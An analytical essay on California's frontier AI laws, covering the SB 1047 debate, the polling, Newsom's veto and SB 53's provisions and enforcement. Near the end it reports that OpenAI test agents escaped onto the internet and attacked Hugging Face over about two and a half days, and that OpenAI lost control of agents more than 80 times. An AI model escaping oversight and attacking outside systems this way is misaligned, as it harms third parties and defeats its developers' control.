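In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August that legislators in Sacramento usually handle such problems in separate bills. He listed nine bills he supported on discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation, but none on the environment or the replacement of workers.

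Lofgren's main objection was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She wrote that developers had no standardised tests for deciding whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the bill relied on guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not exist yet. Wiener answered that NIST had just published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models, and that leading companies had promised in Seoul in May to test their models. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear.

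Lofgren was right about the state of the science, since a draft is not yet a standard and a promise to test doesn't settle which test to use. But she overstated how much the bill depended on it, writing as if developers had to follow the guidance when they only had to *consider* it. Wiener's argument about waiting also has merit, because standards often develop in response to a legal duty, but it supports a duty to test and report better than a duty to reach a particular level of safety.

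On open-weight models, Wiener corrected her claim that developers would need a "kill switch" for models they had already released. He did not answer her other point, that companies would stop publishing weights if they were liable for how others used them. He also did not mention the federal report she cited, in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised in July against restricting open weights for the time being.

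### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic agreed with Lofgren that the science was young, but still wanted a law. In a 23 July letter, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if Wiener accepted all its amendments. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy, and found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It doubted that state officials who had never built a frontier model would do better.

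Anthropic therefore wanted the state to rely on deterrence. Each large developer would publish a safety plan but decide for itself what to put in it. If weaknesses in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer had no plan, failed to follow its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent.

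In the letter, Anthropic also answered Midha's car comparison better than Wiener did. It wrote that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its laptop, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help him. That gives the developer a duty the laptop maker does not have. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because the terrorist can remove the refusals. Deterrence also has a more general weakness, since a lawsuit after thousands of deaths comes too late for the victims, and the company may be unable to pay.

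### The August amendments

Wiener accepted many of the proposals on 15 August, when the bill left its last Assembly committee. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the changes for the sponsors, and the main ones appear in the final text.

| Subject | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Remove | Removed |
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish, and let an existing agency raise the computing threshold | Abolished; an existing agency updates the threshold every year, with the board's approval |
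| Legal standard | Judge "reasonable care" partly by the quality of the safety plan | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"; the plan's quality is one factor |
| Fine-tuner becomes a developer | At $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million |
| Fines on developers before harm | Only for failures of honesty or planning, or an imminent catastrophe | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
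| Court orders before harm | Same limits as for fines | Possible for any violation |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Remove | Kept |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |

Wiener restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state punish a company that never wrote a safety plan, even if nothing had gone wrong. Under the final text, the attorney general could not fine that company until its violation caused harm or an imminent threat, though cloud companies and auditors could still be fined for some violations that caused neither.

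He did keep an important power that let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to obey any part of the law before anyone was hurt. Calvin noted that California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. In a second letter in August, Anthropic (2024) called the arrangement "substantially narrower" than before but "still a vector for overreach".

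Brookings judged that "reasonable assurance" had probably demanded more of developers than its replacement, "reasonable care", but that courts had centuries of experience with the latter. The change gave developers legal certainty but probably protected the public less rigorously. The audit provision became stricter, as annual outside audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the July text.

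The change only partly helped open-weight developers. A company that had carefully tested stripped versions of its model could now defend its conduct even if it turned out to be wrong. Wiener also made clear that a developer was not responsible for harm its model had not materially helped to cause. But a separate clause still prohibited releasing any model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that clause did not mention reasonable care.

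The new $10 million floor also seems to have introduced a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded copies whose safeguards had been removed cheaply, which were the whole basis of the open-weight objection. A court might well have avoided that result by finding that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm.

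The amendments won over some critics but not others. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, Fortune (2024) reported. The House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged the improvements in a letter of 19 August, but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's structure.

### How popular was the bill?

Throughout the summer Wiener's side could also cite public support. In a press release on the California State Senate website, his office described support in the polls as "overwhelming" and bipartisan. When Piper said in July that 77 percent of Californians were in favour, Wiener replied that he thought "the vast majority of people" would support what he was asking for. Fortune (2024) cited support of nearly 80 percent when it reported the veto.

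The 77 percent comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), and the later figure from Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a YouGov poll. Both polls described the bill in almost the same words: companies would test their most powerful systems, and would have to add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could be used to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Neither question included an argument against the bill. The YouGov sample was also national, and Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) disclosed that a co-sponsor of the bill had commissioned the poll. The 80 percent in that title is the share who wanted Newsom to sign the bill, and the published results for that question list no "not sure" answer.

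In the opponents' own poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) found only 28 percent in favour after telling voters that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". This was a worse distortion than anything in the supporters' polls, since the bill did not cover small startups.

Two surveys that gave both sides' arguments are more useful. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran the first in July and published it as *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI also published the second, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote its questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI.

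| Dates in 2024 | Poll | Support | Oppose | Arguments given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research | 77% | Not given | None against |
| 9 July | AIPI | 59% | 20% | Both sides |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | 28% | 46% | Against only |
| 11–13 September | YouGov, national | 78% | 12% | None against |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Ball | 62% | 25% | Both sides |

About 60 percent is therefore a better estimate of Californian support than nearly 80. That is still a clear majority, and the joint poll found 53 percent support even among Republicans. But some of that support was weak. When Colson and Ball named prominent people on each side, only 48 percent agreed more with the supporters, while 33 percent agreed more with the critics. In the July survey, 38 percent were not sure how their legislators should vote.

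The public also seems to have been less willing than Wiener to compromise with Anthropic. In AIPI's August *Poll*, 69 percent of respondents wanted the state to enforce safety standards before harm occurred, and 17 percent preferred to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe.

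## The veto and the change to a transparency law, August 2024 to 2026

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 despite the amendments he had made six days earlier, and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. The bill would have had a state board and the attorney general oversee protection against biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI thought that the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies knew far more about such dangers, and that states would only compete with them for scarce experts. It also wanted a single set of rules to help the country stay ahead of China. It was content to leave narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, to the states.

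Wiener replied the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He took this as a sign that OpenAI found the core duties reasonable. He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter.

Wiener was nearly right about OpenAI's letter. It mentioned the safety protocols and the new board, but only to object that the state rather than the federal government would oversee them. His inference that OpenAI considered the bill's provisions workable was more doubtful, because the company wrote that it supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", not the provisions themselves.

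Members of Congress were also pressing for a veto. Fortune reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, who represented San Francisco, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". The Assembly nevertheless passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Wiener's press releases, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give the votes as 49–15 and 29–9.

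### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people used a system, and would apply strict standards to a large model even for basic tasks that involved no critical decisions or sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

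Newsom did not accept OpenAI's argument. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Wiener answered in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom was accusing the bill of both not going far enough and going too far. He added that he would have welcomed these criticisms while he still had time to amend it. Newsom's two complaints do call for different changes, one to cover more models and the other to cover fewer uses. A law based on what each model can do and where people use it might have satisfied both. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The veto message therefore doesn't explain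 very well why he rejected one bill and accepted the other. He more likely accepted SB 53 because it required much less of the companies.

### How SB 53 grew

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to study frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Wiener later said two people in the group had opposed SB 1047 and one had been more sympathetic.

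In January 2025, before the experts had finished their report, Wiener introduced SB 53. At first it contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections, the two least controversial parts of SB 1047. He said he would consider adding more once the report was finished.

The experts' final report came out on 17 June. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify", according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government would have ways to check the disclosures. The experts also wrote that evidence of AI helping novices towards biological and other weapons had grown since their March draft.

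Wiener then added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Assembly was still amending these on 5 September, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The San Francisco Public Press attributed some of the changes to lobbying by technology companies. Winshell (2025) argued there, in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that the state had traded away provisions on safety and liability. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

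Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. In the California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", which Wiener said Newsom had not done the year before.

### Looking back on SB 1047

Wiener gave his fullest account of the two bills on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, in an episode Frazier and colleagues published on 21 October 2025. He said he had expected SB 1047 to be "a typical tech regulation bill", with some opposition and negotiation. Instead, he said, everyone projected their hopes and fears about AI onto it, and opponents and some supporters described a much bigger bill than the one he had written. He called the fight "exceptionally painful" and said he had lost supporters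 of his own over it. He took comfort in polls he remembered as "pushing 80% support", although the joint poll he also cited had found 62 percent.

The opponents' exaggerations are easy to confirm, starting with YC's claim about prison. Wiener gave no example of a supporter exaggerating, though he had sometimes understated the attorney general's powers himself. He also recalled that Newsom's veto message described the bill as having created its own weather system, but the phrase does not appear there.

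Wiener called SB 1047 "a liability law", under which a developer had to test its models and could be held liable if it did not and something bad happened. "That didn't fly," he said, so SB 53 was largely a transparency law. It required companies to be open about what they did on safety but did not dictate what they had to do.

This summary is helpful but oversimplifies both bills. Under SB 1047, a court could have ordered a developer to do its testing before anything went wrong, and SB 53 requires more than transparency.

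### Can a company say it has no safety policy?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought he and Frazier might have found a loophole in SB 53 that would let a company comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. Wiener agreed that this would comply, but said a company that had decided to "blow it off" would have to admit this publicly. He expected the embarrassment to deter nearly all companies.

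SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). A large company that announced it had no framework would therefore be admitting a violation. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

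Wiener made the opposite mistake about smaller developers. He said they had to publish a summary of their safety policy, but the statute requires them to publish only some basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that didn't publish these facts would face no fine under it.

| Subject | Wiener's description | Statute |
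|---|---|---|
| Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a full safety policy, or admit to having none | Must write, follow and publish a framework covering ten subjects |
| Developers with less revenue | Publish a summary of their policy | Publish basic facts about each model |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, within 15 days; if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, tell a suitable authority within 24 hours |
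| Redactions | Allowed for trade secrets | Also allowed for cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance; the developer must justify them and keep the original for five years |
| Whistleblowers | Protected even if the company has broken no law | The same, but only for staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents |

The law's 10^26 FLOP threshold includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. The law addresses single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, twice the damage figure in SB 1047.

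Wiener was right to call the whistleblower rule significant. An employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe without having to show that the company broke a law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. CalCompute is still only a plan. The statute sets up a group to design it, but only if the legislature provides money. Wiener told the hosts that more than one University of California campus wanted to house the cluster. When Rozenshtein asked whether the state could afford it, he said the law at least got "our foot in the door".

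A smaller version of Rozenshtein's loophole does exist. The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for any of them. A company could write an undemanding framework and comply with it fully. Since the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise promising less. The company would have to publish and justify any important change within 30 days, so the public embarrassment Wiener was counting on could still help.

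His answer also matters for a possible challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Rozenshtein brought up *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court decision from the 1980s that lets governments require companies to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information. He suggested that SB 53 might pass this test because companies only had to report what they already did, and a company that did nothing could say so. That defence is weaker if a large company has to write a framework whether it wants one or not. Wiener replied that if safety disclosures were unconstitutional, the financial reports that companies file with federal regulators might be too. The comparison is reasonable, but he also recalled that San Francisco had to repeal his law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks because the city was losing in court.

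### Why not leave it to Congress?

Wiener's case for state action hardly changed between his reply to OpenAI and the Lawfare interview. Congress could pass a national law, but he didn't expect it to. California had adopted net neutrality and data privacy laws in 2018, and seven years later there was still no federal version of either. He found the lack of a federal privacy law "just bizarre".

He added that some Republicans in Washington wanted to block state regulation and put nothing in its place. Under Ajit Pai, the Federal Communications Commission had dropped its net neutrality rules and tried to forbid states from writing their own, but a court overturned the ban. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to block state regulation of AI, and the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1.

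These examples are good evidence that Congress can take a long time to act. OpenAI had compared AI to the internet, which it described as regulated mainly at the federal level. The examples also weaken that comparison, because Wiener's net neutrality law already regulated internet providers in California.

Frazier, one of the hosts, asked how Wiener could welcome a California law with national effects while objecting when Texas tried to apply its abortion laws to people elsewhere. Wiener saw a "huge difference" between imprisoning someone from another state and setting rules for companies that do business in California. He added that protecting people from chemical weapons was good and that jailing people for helping with abortions was bad. Many people would agree, but a rule about which state may regulate what also has to work for people who disagree about abortion. His point about doing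 business in California is better, although SB 53 never mentions it. The law defines a frontier developer as any "person" who trains a sufficiently large model. a16z had pointed out the same omission in SB 1047.

Rozenshtein's objection was harder to answer. He thought California was within its legal rights, and that states could sensibly regulate local matters such as data centres' electricity use or the use of AI in hiring. But he argued that the way OpenAI or Anthropic builds its next model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California, and that California had leverage over the companies because they happened to be in San Francisco. "But isn't that kind of why we have Congress?" he asked.

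Wiener mostly agreed. He said it would be ideal to have a "functional federal government" rather than 50 different sets of rules, and he would object only to a weak federal law that overrode stronger state ones. He also argued that California should lead on safety because it dominates the industry. That dominance explains why California's laws are effective, but it doesn't address Rozenshtein's question of why Californians should decide for everyone else.

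The text of SB 53 supports a better reply than the one Wiener gave. People in Minnesota can read a published safety framework as easily as people in California. The Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The law also does not apply where federal law preempts it. It is therefore fairly easy to defend as a temporary measure until Congress acts. Wiener evidently did not oppose preemption as such, because SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting new rules on the same subject.

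### The first year of the law

In the interview, Wiener said he expected "pretty good compliance", some disputes with companies that redacted too much, and real enforcement by Attorney General Rob Bonta. He also hoped that the states would work together to keep their laws consistent.

It is too early to say much about compliance. The law is less than a year old, and the state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026 by Ziosi and a dozen others, leaves some basic questions open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It calls SB 53 "a critical first step" but says the state should make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The report is not neutral, since one of its authors, Cuéllar,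 helped lead the group whose advice the law follows.

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The allegation relied on the law's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks, a requirement Wiener had left out when he described the law to Lawfare. The dispute shows that this requirement may be hard to enforce when a company writes and interprets its own rules.

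A much more serious case followed in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Bonta's office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and he sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents working together for about two and a half days, and alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of their escape in the preceding weeks. Bonta also alleged that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). OpenAI answered that it was being singled out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

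Wiener was right that Bonta would be willing to act. But the caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. This is not surprising, because such an attack fits awkwardly into the new law's reporting rules. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer counts if the deception materially increases such a risk. The Hugging Face attack might have met the deception test, but a company could argue otherwise. The duty to manage risks from models in internal use seems more relevant, since these agents were running on experimental models inside OpenAI. Even then, the maximum fine would be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

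Wiener's hope for cooperation has come closer to being fulfilled. Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, though neither state simply copied it. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Wiener had secured an audit requirement in SB 1047 but lost it with the veto. A developer working in all three states will have to meet the strictest version of each rule. The laws are still a patchwork, but a much less confusing one than OpenAI predicted.

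Wiener and the lawmakers behind the other two laws also appealed jointly to the companies in 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* urged the leading developers to agree on a pace for building more powerful models, so that safety research could catch up. Outside parties would verify that everyone kept to it. The request was unexpected from Wiener, who had said after the veto that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". The three lawmakers stressed that the agreement would not replace state, federal or international action, and that companies should not keep racing while governments tried to catch up.

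Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November 2026, though Barmann noted that a bill was pending and that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. In California, Bonta and a state senator proposed going further, with what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) called "speed limits" on AI development.

In November 2026, Wiener won San Francisco's seat in Congress after his opponent, city supervisor Connie Chan, conceded (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). He will be able to take up the question of a national standard there when he succeeds Pelosi in January. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 and, according to CBS News (2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*), endorsed Chan.
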